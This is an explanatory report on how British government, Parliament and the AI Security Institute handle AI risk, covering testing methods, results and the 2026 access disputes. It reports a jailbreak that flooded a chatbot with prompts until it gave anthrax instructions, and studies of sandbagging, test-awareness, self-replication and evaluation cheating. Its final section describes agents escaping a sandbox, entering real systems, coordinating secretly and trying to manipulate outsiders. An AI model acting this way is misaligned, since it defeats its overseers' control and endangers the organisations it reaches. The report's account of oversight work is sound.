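# AI risk in British government, Parliament and elections

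## How Britain is governed and how AI risk became a political matter

British governments have treated the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter for the state since 2023. In November of that year Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and announced a government body to test the most powerful models. That body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models for dangerous abilities but has no regulatory power, as The New York Times noted in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By early December 2026 Parliament had not passed any Act on building such models, though the Labour Party had promised binding rules before it won the election of July 2024. Andy Burnham, Labour's second prime minister since that election, told MPs on 30 November 2026 that AI was at a "tipping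 point".

### Who can act

Voters in the United Kingdom elect 650 members of Parliament (MPs), one per constituency, to the House of Commons, and the monarch asks whoever can command a majority there to become prime minister and form a government. That person is usually the leader of the largest party, so a party in government can change the prime minister between elections by changing its leader. Andy Burnham came to office this way. Keir Starmer, who had led Labour to victory in 2024, resigned as party leader on 22 June 2026, according to WXXI News in *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026). Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, had re-entered Parliament at a special election that month. He became Labour leader on Friday 17 July and prime minister on Monday 20 July, the seventh person to hold the office in a decade.

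The Prime Minister picks the ministers. The most senior ministers form the Cabinet and defend its decisions in public, even those they argued against in private. A prime minister can also create and abolish departments without an Act of Parliament, and responsibility for AI has moved this way twice in under four years. Sunak set up a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023, and Burnham broke it up within days of taking office. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Online safety went to the culture department, and science to an enlarged business department.

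Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. There is no single ministry of AI, and Narayan works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department, as Raconteur reported in *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* On 30 November Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

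The civil service works under ministers, and its officials are politically neutral and keep their jobs when the government changes. Outsiders also join temporarily for particular tasks. A week after the Bletchley summit, MPs questioned an outsider and a permanent official in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The outsider, Matt Clifford, was an investor whom Sunak had brought in to prepare the summit, and he was two days from leaving. The official, Emran Mian, had worked under the committee's chair, Greg Clark, when Clark was a minister.

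Most MPs are not ministers. They can press the government through votes, questions and select committees, which are cross-party groups that take evidence and publish recommendations. The government must respond to these recommendations but does not have to accept them. The chairs of the Commons committees form the Liaison Committee, which questions the Prime Minister. Burnham gave his November warning there.

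The second chamber, the House of Lords, has no elected members; most are appointed for life. It revises bills and can delay most of them by about a year. By convention it does not reject a bill that carries out an election promise.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own governments, which run health and education and so decide much of how hospitals and schools there use AI. The UK government remains responsible for national security, telecommunications and foreign affairs, and most proposals for dealing with the most powerful models concern those areas.

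### From a promise to an Act

A party's manifesto, its published programme for an election, has political weight but no legal force. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article in LabourList, quoted that line back at the party. After an election, a promise has to win a place in the King's Speech, the list of planned bills that the monarch reads out at the start of each parliamentary session, usually about once a year. Departments compete for places, and the LabourList article blamed "competing priorities" for the absence of an AI bill more than a year after the election.

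Before introducing a bill, ministers often publish a white paper, which sets out policy and invites comment. The bill's first reading is a formality. At second reading, MPs debate and vote on the principle. A smaller group then goes through the text clause by clause in committee, and the whole House can amend it again at report stage. Third reading is the final vote. The bill then repeats these stages in the other House, and the two Houses send amendments back and forth until they agree. The monarch's Royal Assent, today a formality, turns the bill into an Act. Bills that have not passed by the end of the parliamentary session lapse unless Parliament agrees to carry them over.

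Commons rules give government business priority on almost every sitting day. The exceptions are 20 days a session for the opposition parties, 13 Fridays for bills from MPs who are not ministers, and some days for backbench debates. The government proposes a timetable for its own bills, and its majority votes it through. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024. Even with that majority, Starmer had to remove the main cuts from a welfare bill in July 2025 because his own MPs opposed them. But a majority of that size means an AI bill that ministers dislike is unlikely ever to reach a deciding vote, however many MPs would support it.

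No party has a majority in the House of Lords and ministers cannot cut debate short there, so peers have more room than MPs to add new provisions to a bill already going through Parliament. In autumn 2026, the Lords added powers over AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns the protection of essential services.

An Act may also let ministers fill in the detail later through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines lightly and almost never rejects.

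Much of what Britain has done about AI did not require an Act of Parliament. Ministers can spend money, hire scientists, sign voluntary agreements with companies and negotiate with other states without one. Sunak's government founded AISI this way and informed Parliament in a policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Because no legislation was needed, the government could act quickly, and a later prime minister could undo the decision just as quickly.

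The next general election must take place by 15 August 2029. Under the Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022, a Parliament ends automatically five years after it first met, in this case on 9 July 2029, and polling follows 25 working days later. The Prime Minister may ask the King for an earlier date.

### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, most of them American or Chinese. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the term was contentious before Bletchley, and he called the declaration signed there the first shared statement of what it covers. The models that count as frontier also change over time. Clifford's example in 2023 was GPT-4, the OpenAI model then used in the paid version of ChatGPT. It had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected the next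 year's models to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. A changing definition is less of a problem for researchers than for anyone drafting a bill, who needs a threshold that companies can tell they have crossed.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Most leading American companies keep their weights private and sell access to their models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and retrain the models. Clifford, who used the broader term "open source", told the MPs that supporters want powerful systems to be open to inspection and not controlled solely by a few American companies, while opponents argue that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, in The Week, mistakenly contrasts open-weight models with "frontier"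 ones. "Frontier" refers to a model's capability, not its availability, so a model can be both.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. In his *Letter AI Security Institute* to Parliament, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in 2025, distinguished between danger from "malicious actors misusing AI models" and danger "from the models themselves".

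Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. Public discussion often confuses it with something weaker that is already happening. In the letter that Burnham read to the Liaison Committee, AISI stated as fact that companies now use AI to build their next models, and said there is evidence that this speeds development. It called it highly uncertain whether AI could build them "without any human involvement". Burnham went further and said the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, attributed those words to AISI's letter. In the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne posted, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), they are the Prime Minister's own, spoken between two quotations from the letter.

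### Risks that politicians run together

"AI risk" in a British debate can mean at least five things, and they call for different remedies.

Misuse is harm that people do with AI, such as fraud, cyberattacks or getting help with a chemical or biological weapon. Governments can limit who gets the dangerous abilities and strengthen the defences of likely targets. Loss of control comes from the system itself and could begin inside the company that builds it, before any customer uses it, so any remedy has to apply to the developer. Job losses are a matter of economic policy, even if every system works as intended. Harm to children includes chatbots that give dangerous advice or foster dependence, and sexual images that abusers make with AI, which are also a form of misuse. Bias is unfair treatment by a system that, for example, screens job applicants or loan requests. Equality and data protection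 law already apply to it.

Officials have varied in what they count as an AI safety or security risk. When Greg Clark asked Clifford in 2023 whether bias was a safety risk, Clifford said he thought it was, and he also counted election interference and misinformation. Fifteen months later Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said its scientists would study weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control, and were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

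The confusion has practical effects. In a Commons exchange of 20 May 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, an MP asked what the government would do, beyond voluntary commitments, about AI systems that might threaten human existence. The minister pointed to existing rules that apply to AI "at the point of use" and to new powers over chatbots under the Crime and Policing Act 2026. These measures may protect children, but they do not cover a model before its developer releases it, when the danger the MP raised could begin.

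Burnham raised two kinds of AI risk at his committee hearing, loss of control and misuse. Besides citing AISI's warning about control, he said that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, had been "enabled using AI tools", judging by its speed and nature, as LBC reported in *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. If he is right, the attack is good evidence of misuse, but it has no bearing on whether AI systems will slip out of human control.

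### How the subject reached the top of government

For most of the 2010s, British policymakers paid little attention to warnings of AI catastrophe. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) dates the first British concern about catastrophic AI risk to around 2012, with the rise of the London company DeepMind. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave public warnings in 2014. In 2016 a Commons committee worried chiefly about bias and wanted more study before any regulation. In 2018 a Lords committee found many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality" and judged the real risks "far more mundane". It also suggested that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. Britain hosted a summit four years later than proposed, on a different theme.

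Boris Johnson, Prime Minister from 2019, asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy immediately followed. His government took what it called a "pro-innovation" approach, under which existing regulators would oversee the use of AI in their own sectors, with no general AI law. The National AI Strategy of 2021 proposed work on catastrophic risks in a section at the end.

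After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the politics of AI changed faster than the policy. The white paper of March 2023 kept the sector-by-sector approach and proposed no new law for the time being. Two months later Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He told The New York Times that the pace of progress "was surprising even to them". The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, about the advisory post he later took at Anthropic, dates the meeting to 24 May. By November he had held his AI safety summit and set up his institute. Ritchie and colleagues, who favour a regulator for the most advanced AI development, point out that under Sunak Britain, unlike the European Union, did not regulate how companies develop frontier models.

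Labour promised to close that gap, then spent much of its first two years in office presenting AI as a source of growth. Burnham gave the subject little attention at first, but by November 2026 he was calling the speed of its rise as a political issue "unbelievable".

The main dates are these:

- 29 March 2023: Sunak's government publishes its white paper on AI regulation.
- 24 May 2023: Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
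- 1–2 November 2023: 28 countries, including the United States and China, sign the Bletchley declaration.
- 4 July 2024: Labour wins the general election.
- 13 January 2025: Starmer's government launches its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for growth.
- 14 February 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- April 2026: AISI tests Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public over its hacking abilities.
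- 20 July 2026: Burnham replaces Starmer as Prime Minister.
- 22 July 2026: the Cabinet Office announces that it will take over AISI and AI strategy.
- 9 September 2026: the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raises AI risk at Prime Minister's Questions, as LBC reported in *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham gives his "tipping point" warning to the Liaison Committee.

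## How the AI Security Institute gathers evidence

The warning that Burnham read to MPs on 30 November 2026 came from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026). AISI is a research body that tests products made by others. American companies own nearly all the models that matter most to it, and they decide what it may see and when.

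### Origin, people and money

AISI grew out of a meeting Sunak held with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind six months before the Bletchley summit. Sunak said they told him that AI's progress had large implications for government, jobs and national security. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he told The New York Times three years later. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, co-founded the institute and still chaired it in 2026. He had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 the newspaper reported that it could reach $900 billion.

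AISI hires from the companies that build frontier models, because most of the people who understand those models best work there. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to the institute. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in the first half of 2026, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and many recruits have turned down offers worth millions to do what some call a government "tour of duty". Herbie Bradley, who helped set the institute up, has since left for San Francisco to found an AI start-up, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*.

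AISI has reported weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, so its published work gives little reason to worry that testers will be lenient with past or future employers. But outsiders see only part of its work.

The AI Security Institute is well resourced by government standards, with £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual budget.

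AISI has answered to the Cabinet Office since Burnham broke up its original department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet handles overall strategy. Dunlop (2026), in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, called the break-up a mistake. She argued that DSIT could consider AI together with other technologies and the government's own digital services, whereas neither of the AI minister's two departments runs those services. But the move had an advantage for AISI, which is now closer to the Prime Minister. The change has also been untidy, as the web page that carried the November letter to Burnham still placed AISI in DSIT four months after he abolished it.

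The leadership changed at about the same time. De Zoete was director by early September. Leung, who was AISI's chief technologist and Prime Minister Burnham's adviser on AI, gave up her full-time posts at the end of that month for personal reasons and became vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records. She continued to advise part-time.

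### "Safety" becomes "security"

Ministers maintained that renaming the institute in February 2025 changed little. In the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and Hogarth added that the focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the priorities were those the team had "always focused on".

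Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* said that the renamed AI Security Institute (AISI) would give up work on bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" to focus on cyber security and crime. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that commenters on AISI's LinkedIn announcement objected that safety is the broader idea. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) interpreted the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that such models have security weaknesses of their own.

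The critics have the stronger argument on bias, since Kyle excluded a subject that Clifford had counted as a safety risk. At the end of the year, Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing had changed. The practical loss may have been small if Hogarth was right about what the staff had been doing all along.

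Computing was wrong about the rest. AISI continued to study whether models can copy themselves, hide their abilities or escape oversight, along with some subjects that few people would consider security matters, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It also took on more work. A new team began research with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, including the making of child sexual abuse images. Kyle told the chair of the Commons science committee that he had instructed AISI to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

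### How an evaluation works

AISI negotiates access to models before evaluating them. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that by 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all agreed to share frontier models before releasing them. The government's wider memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere also include commitments to work with AISI. It is unclear how much the companies reveal beyond the models themselves. AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches", while The New York Times reported that its researchers do not learn how companies train and create the top models. Both could be true if the companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details.

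The testers then choose among several methods. They can ask the model questions with known answers and mark its responses automatically. They can also set it a long written task, such as a laboratory protocol, or place it in a simulated environment, such as a mock computer network. Experts also attack its safeguards by hand, and some studies measure how much better people do with the model than without it. Because a model's output varies between attempts, AISI normally runs each task ten times.

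The Institute also has to decide which scaffold to give the model. A scaffold is software that lets a model use tools and break a job into parts. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the success rate on a public set of software problems by almost 40% compared with a minimal one. A score therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

In May 2026, The New York Times watched an attack on a chatbot's safeguards. Four experts asked the chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

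AISI gives its findings to the company, which tries to fix the faults and reports back. For example, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons. CEPA says OpenAI fixed them all before launch. AISI cannot order a fix, and the company decides whether to release the model.

AISI briefs ministers and officials, and runs exercises with the national security agencies to rehearse what they would do as models improve. Results can spread quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AISI published its findings six days later, and on 15 April two ministers warned every British business about AI-assisted hacking in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that in October Narayan also gave AISI the job of working out, with the culture department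 and the National Cyber Security Centre, how to contain incidents caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

AISI publishes papers and free testing software, but it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. It also withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks so that nobody can copy them. It sometimes reports on a model by name, as it did with Mythos, but its main public survey pools the results and avoids comparing developers. Readers therefore cannot use the survey to judge whether a company was right to release a particular model.

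### What it has measured

The AI Security Institute's December 2025 survey, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, draws on two years of tests on more than 30 systems. It focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour (mid-2025) |
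| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | 5% (2023) | 60% (2025) |
| Score on open-ended biology questions, against experts with PhDs | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |

For the second row, experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person. AISI then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a method it took from METR, an American non-profit that measures AI abilities. An "hour" here is an hour of human work, and the model may need far less. AISI found that this length doubled roughly every eight months, and called that figure an upper bound, so the true pace may have been quicker. By April 2026 ministers were citing an AISI finding that cyber abilities were doubling every four months, as Tom Quinn reported for the technology site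 Digit. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by eight.

AISI's most telling result in biology comes from a trial that asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities. If one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean just over half of the model group did. This is a large effect, but it concerns written instructions, which a person must still carry out, and AISI checked only selected protocols in a real laboratory.

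In April 2026 a model completed all of a simulated attack on a corporate network for the first time. The attack has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. By May, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI could do it much faster than a person. The number of steps matters because errors compound. A system that got each step right 95% of the time, with no chance to retry, would finish all 32 less than one time in five. Earlier tests had mostly examined skills one at a time, while this one showed that models could combine them and recover from errors well enough to finish.

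### What the tests can show

A successful attack proves that a model's safeguards have a weakness. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that they are secure, since somebody with more time or a better idea may succeed. AISI found that safeguards had improved. It broke those of two models released six months apart, and the newer model took 40 times as much expert effort.

Tests of ability are also better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but one that fails may have had poor tools or too little time. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. A model could also fail on purpose. AISI found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, though by December 2025 it had no evidence of any doing so unprompted. It is also studying whether models recognise tests and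 behave differently in them, which would make a reassuring score weak evidence.

There is an error in the other direction too. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure, and unless somebody reads the record of what it did, the score comes out too high. (It has shown a different skill, and perhaps a more worrying one.)

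AISI says that its test results are not a forecast and leave out some of what determines real harm. A mock network cannot reproduce every defence, or a security team that gets suspicious and stops the attack. But during 2026, frontier models being tested by their own developers hacked real organisations, including government bodies. Those incidents prove that the skills carry over to some live systems, though they don't show how often an attack on a well-defended British company would succeed.

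The self-replication tasks are simplified, and the testers instruct the model to attempt them. The rise from 5% to 60% shows growth in an ability that a system would need to escape control. It is not evidence that any system is inclined to try, and AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the time of the report.

### Access by consent

AISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. It needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release, and no British law lets it demand access. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain binding functions, the minister pointed instead to existing regulators (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

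The weakness showed within months of the Bletchley summit, where developers had agreed to submit new models for testing. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that some developers had not done so (Rowe, 2024, *MPs on AI*). The committee wanted the next government to name the developers that refused and publish their reasons.

Relations improved after that. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. On 16 June a minister told the Lords that AISI had also seen Anthropic's Fable model before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same month, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, a problem that no agreement with a company could solve.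 Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models, according to the University of Surrey's announcement of a paper on the episode.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not tested. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that British observers feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted, however, that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6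 Astra only days before. Anthropic's next launch would show whether the omission was a one-off decision or a policy.

The next launch came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico story summarised in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official describing the request as "our policy with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with the Astra test a few weeks earlier, unless American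 officials had already finished testing Astra.

Politico described an arrangement in which the United States would test first and other countries would wait their turn, though some reports called it a ban on foreign testing. The difference could matter little to AISI, because early testing is valuable for finding faults before the public can, and AISI would lose that benefit if it were still waiting when a model launched.

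On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Bloomberg's report in NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, presented this as a reversal of American policy. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together. Narayan did not list all the models, and ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

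If access to closed models failed again, AISI could still test open-weight models without anyone's permission and learn roughly what the frontier had been capable of half a year earlier. In 2026 it found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. If abilities double every four months, AISI's knowledge would be between one and two doublings behind the frontier.

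### A committee kept waiting

The Commons Business and Trade Committee, like companies, had to negotiate for AISI's cooperation. In July 2026 it asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. AISI took almost two months to answer, then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained that "this is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." He asked for a date in a sitting week and a reply by 15 September, and copied the letter to Narayan.

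AISI had some excuse, because it was changing departments in July and its leadership also changed that summer. But by de Zoete's account, its staff were still talking to the companies every day. He wrote to Byrne in July, and in the passages that ITPro and Mint quoted, he defended AISI's access to models. He said that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to any organisation outside the United States, and that AISI's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that marked a jump in what the industry could do.

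## How AI risk reaches ministers and the Prime Minister

AISI can tell the government what a model is able to do, but a minister has to decide whether to act. Since July 2026, several ministers have shared that responsibility.

### Who is responsible for AI

Narayan is Minister for Artificial Intelligence. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) points out that he attends Cabinet but is not a full Cabinet minister. He was a technology investor before he entered Parliament in 2024, and Starmer made him a junior minister in September 2025. A profile from that time, Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, notes that he spoke mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. But in late 2024 he had urged an audience of researchers and policymakers to discuss both catastrophic and more immediate risks rather than choose between them. His head of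 office was a former fellow of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risks and the main funder of Transformer.

Other ministers and officials hold much of the subject that Narayan speaks for:

| Part of government | Its share of AI policy after July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | AISI, overall strategy and the AI Taskforce |
| Business department | Adoption of AI by companies, preparedness, emerging technologies |
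| Culture department | Online safety, digital public services, the government's AI incubator |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Guidance on protecting computer systems, help after attacks |
| Treasury | Spending and tax |

The government argued for this arrangement on the grounds that technology underlies every industry and public service, so every department should deal with it. Ball thought Burnham might have spread AI policy so thinly that nobody could grasp it, and found it unclear how much of that policy Narayan would oversee day to day.

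The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI studies AI models, while the NCSC advises organisations that use them or could be attacked by hackers using them. In August 2026 it published advice on using AI agents securely. It also leads Cyber Shield, a long-term project with industry to use AI in national cyber defence. The Security Minister oversees this work with Narayan.

The Treasury's interest in AI has been largely economic. In January 2026 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who heads the Treasury, joined the technology and business secretaries in writing to the financial regulators about "AI-driven innovation". The Bank of England replied on 1 April with *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*, a letter from Breeden and Woods (2026). By late November the Bank was warning of risks from frontier models, as The Straits Times reported.

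Tax may matter as much to AI companies as any safety rule. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team would consider taxing capital gains at the same rates as income. Frontier companies rely on founders who can easily move abroad and on investors who hope for rare but enormous profits, so Manthorpe considered the next Chancellor's decisions by far the most important question for British AI.

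### The case for growth

Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak, also wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, the main statement of the growth case. He argued that Britain should build AI as well as buy it, because a country with leading companies would gain more from the technology and have more influence over it. His 50 recommendations included a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030. He also proposed AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get quicker planning approval and access to electricity, and wanted regulators to report each year on how they had helped AI innovation. Starmer promised to take all 50 recommendations forward.

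Clifford's plan also addressed safety, recommending that the government continue to support and expand AISI, but Starmer emphasised other things in public. At London Tech Week in June 2025, he acknowledged that people worried about losing their jobs to AI and said "We need to push past it" (Kirkwood, 2025, *London Tech Week*). He announced £1 billion for computing power and a partnership with 11 companies to train 7.5 million workers by 2030. Kirkwood objected that American firms were supplying the models and the training, which would leave the government more dependent on them.

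That dependence makes it harder for ministers to be strict about safety. They want AI companies to invest in Britain and also to submit their models for testing, which no law requires. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI pulled out of a large data centre project in one of the growth zones, citing regulation and energy costs. Narayan disputed that British rules and electricity prices were prohibitive for such projects. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that by September officials had told developers that Britain expected full visibility of new models, and had threatened them with legislation. A minister who carried out that threat would risk losing some investment.

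Growth and safety don't always conflict. A company or hospital is more likely to adopt a system it trusts, and better cyber defences help both. Growth and safety compete more directly for ministers' attention and for time in Parliament, and under Starmer growth usually got more of each.

### Turnover

Four people served as technology secretary between February 2023, when Sunak created the post, and July 2026, when Burnham abolished it. Michelle Donelan held it first, with Chloe Smith covering her maternity leave. Peter Kyle followed in July 2024 and Liz Kendall in September 2025. Excluding Smith, the average tenure was just under 14 months. Three junior ministers for AI served in the same period: Jonathan Camrose, Feryal Clark and Narayan.

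In July 2024 and September 2025, the secretary of state and the junior AI minister left together, so two new ministers had to learn the subject at once. Leo Ringer, an investor and former government adviser, told Transformer that ministers can take a long time to master a new brief, though he thought Narayan had understood the AI brief from the first day. Burnham removed Kendall in July 2026 but promoted Narayan, which preserved some of the ministers' knowledge of AI.

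Abolishing a department adds further delay, because officials have to find out whom they now work for. One consultant who worked closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, expected that people in technology policy would have to deal with three times as many contacts and rebuild those relationships. Both made these predictions in the first fortnight, and the change had disrupted their own work. Their predictions cover the months when the government had to respond to a series of AI incidents.

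### A prime minister with other priorities

AI was not a priority for Burnham before he took office, according to Manthorpe's sources. His team hoped to use AI to improve public services and to spread its economic benefits beyond London. They thought the government was already getting much of AI policy right. Manthorpe asked whether this attitude would survive "an AI shock". On 3 July a comment article in UnHerd (2026) complained of negative briefings about AI from Burnham's team.

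He spent his first week on homelessness, the cost of living and a second headquarters in Manchester. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote that week that his challenge would be to balance domestic priorities with an increasingly tense international situation. A few days later he posted a video and asked in the caption whether AI could build a train. Many people in the technology industry mocked the video and replied that AI could.

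Yet in that same first week he moved AISI into the centre of government and gave Narayan a seat in Cabinet. He later told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister at that level and was now "extremely relieved" that he had, LBC reported. The arrangements for bringing AI risk to his attention were therefore in place before he took much interest in it.

### The summer incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents went beyond their instructions in several tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported incidents of their own. Narayan (2026) described the incidents to Parliament on 7 September in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement, which puts a minister's account on the record without a debate.

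In each case people had given an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little supervision. Some agents got round technical controls, and one used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Some reached real computer systems they were not meant to enter. In one case hundreds of agents set up their own channel and coordinated through it for several days. Agents also tried to get people outside the tests to take actions the operators had not intended.

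Narayan also gave reasons not to exaggerate the incidents. All of them began in test or development environments, and in some the developers had reduced the safeguards to find out how much a model could do. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible as set. Testers had told some models that they were in a simulation, and these models still acted as if that were true after reaching the real internet. These conditions don't make the breaches harmless, but they make them weaker evidence that the models would do the same in ordinary use.

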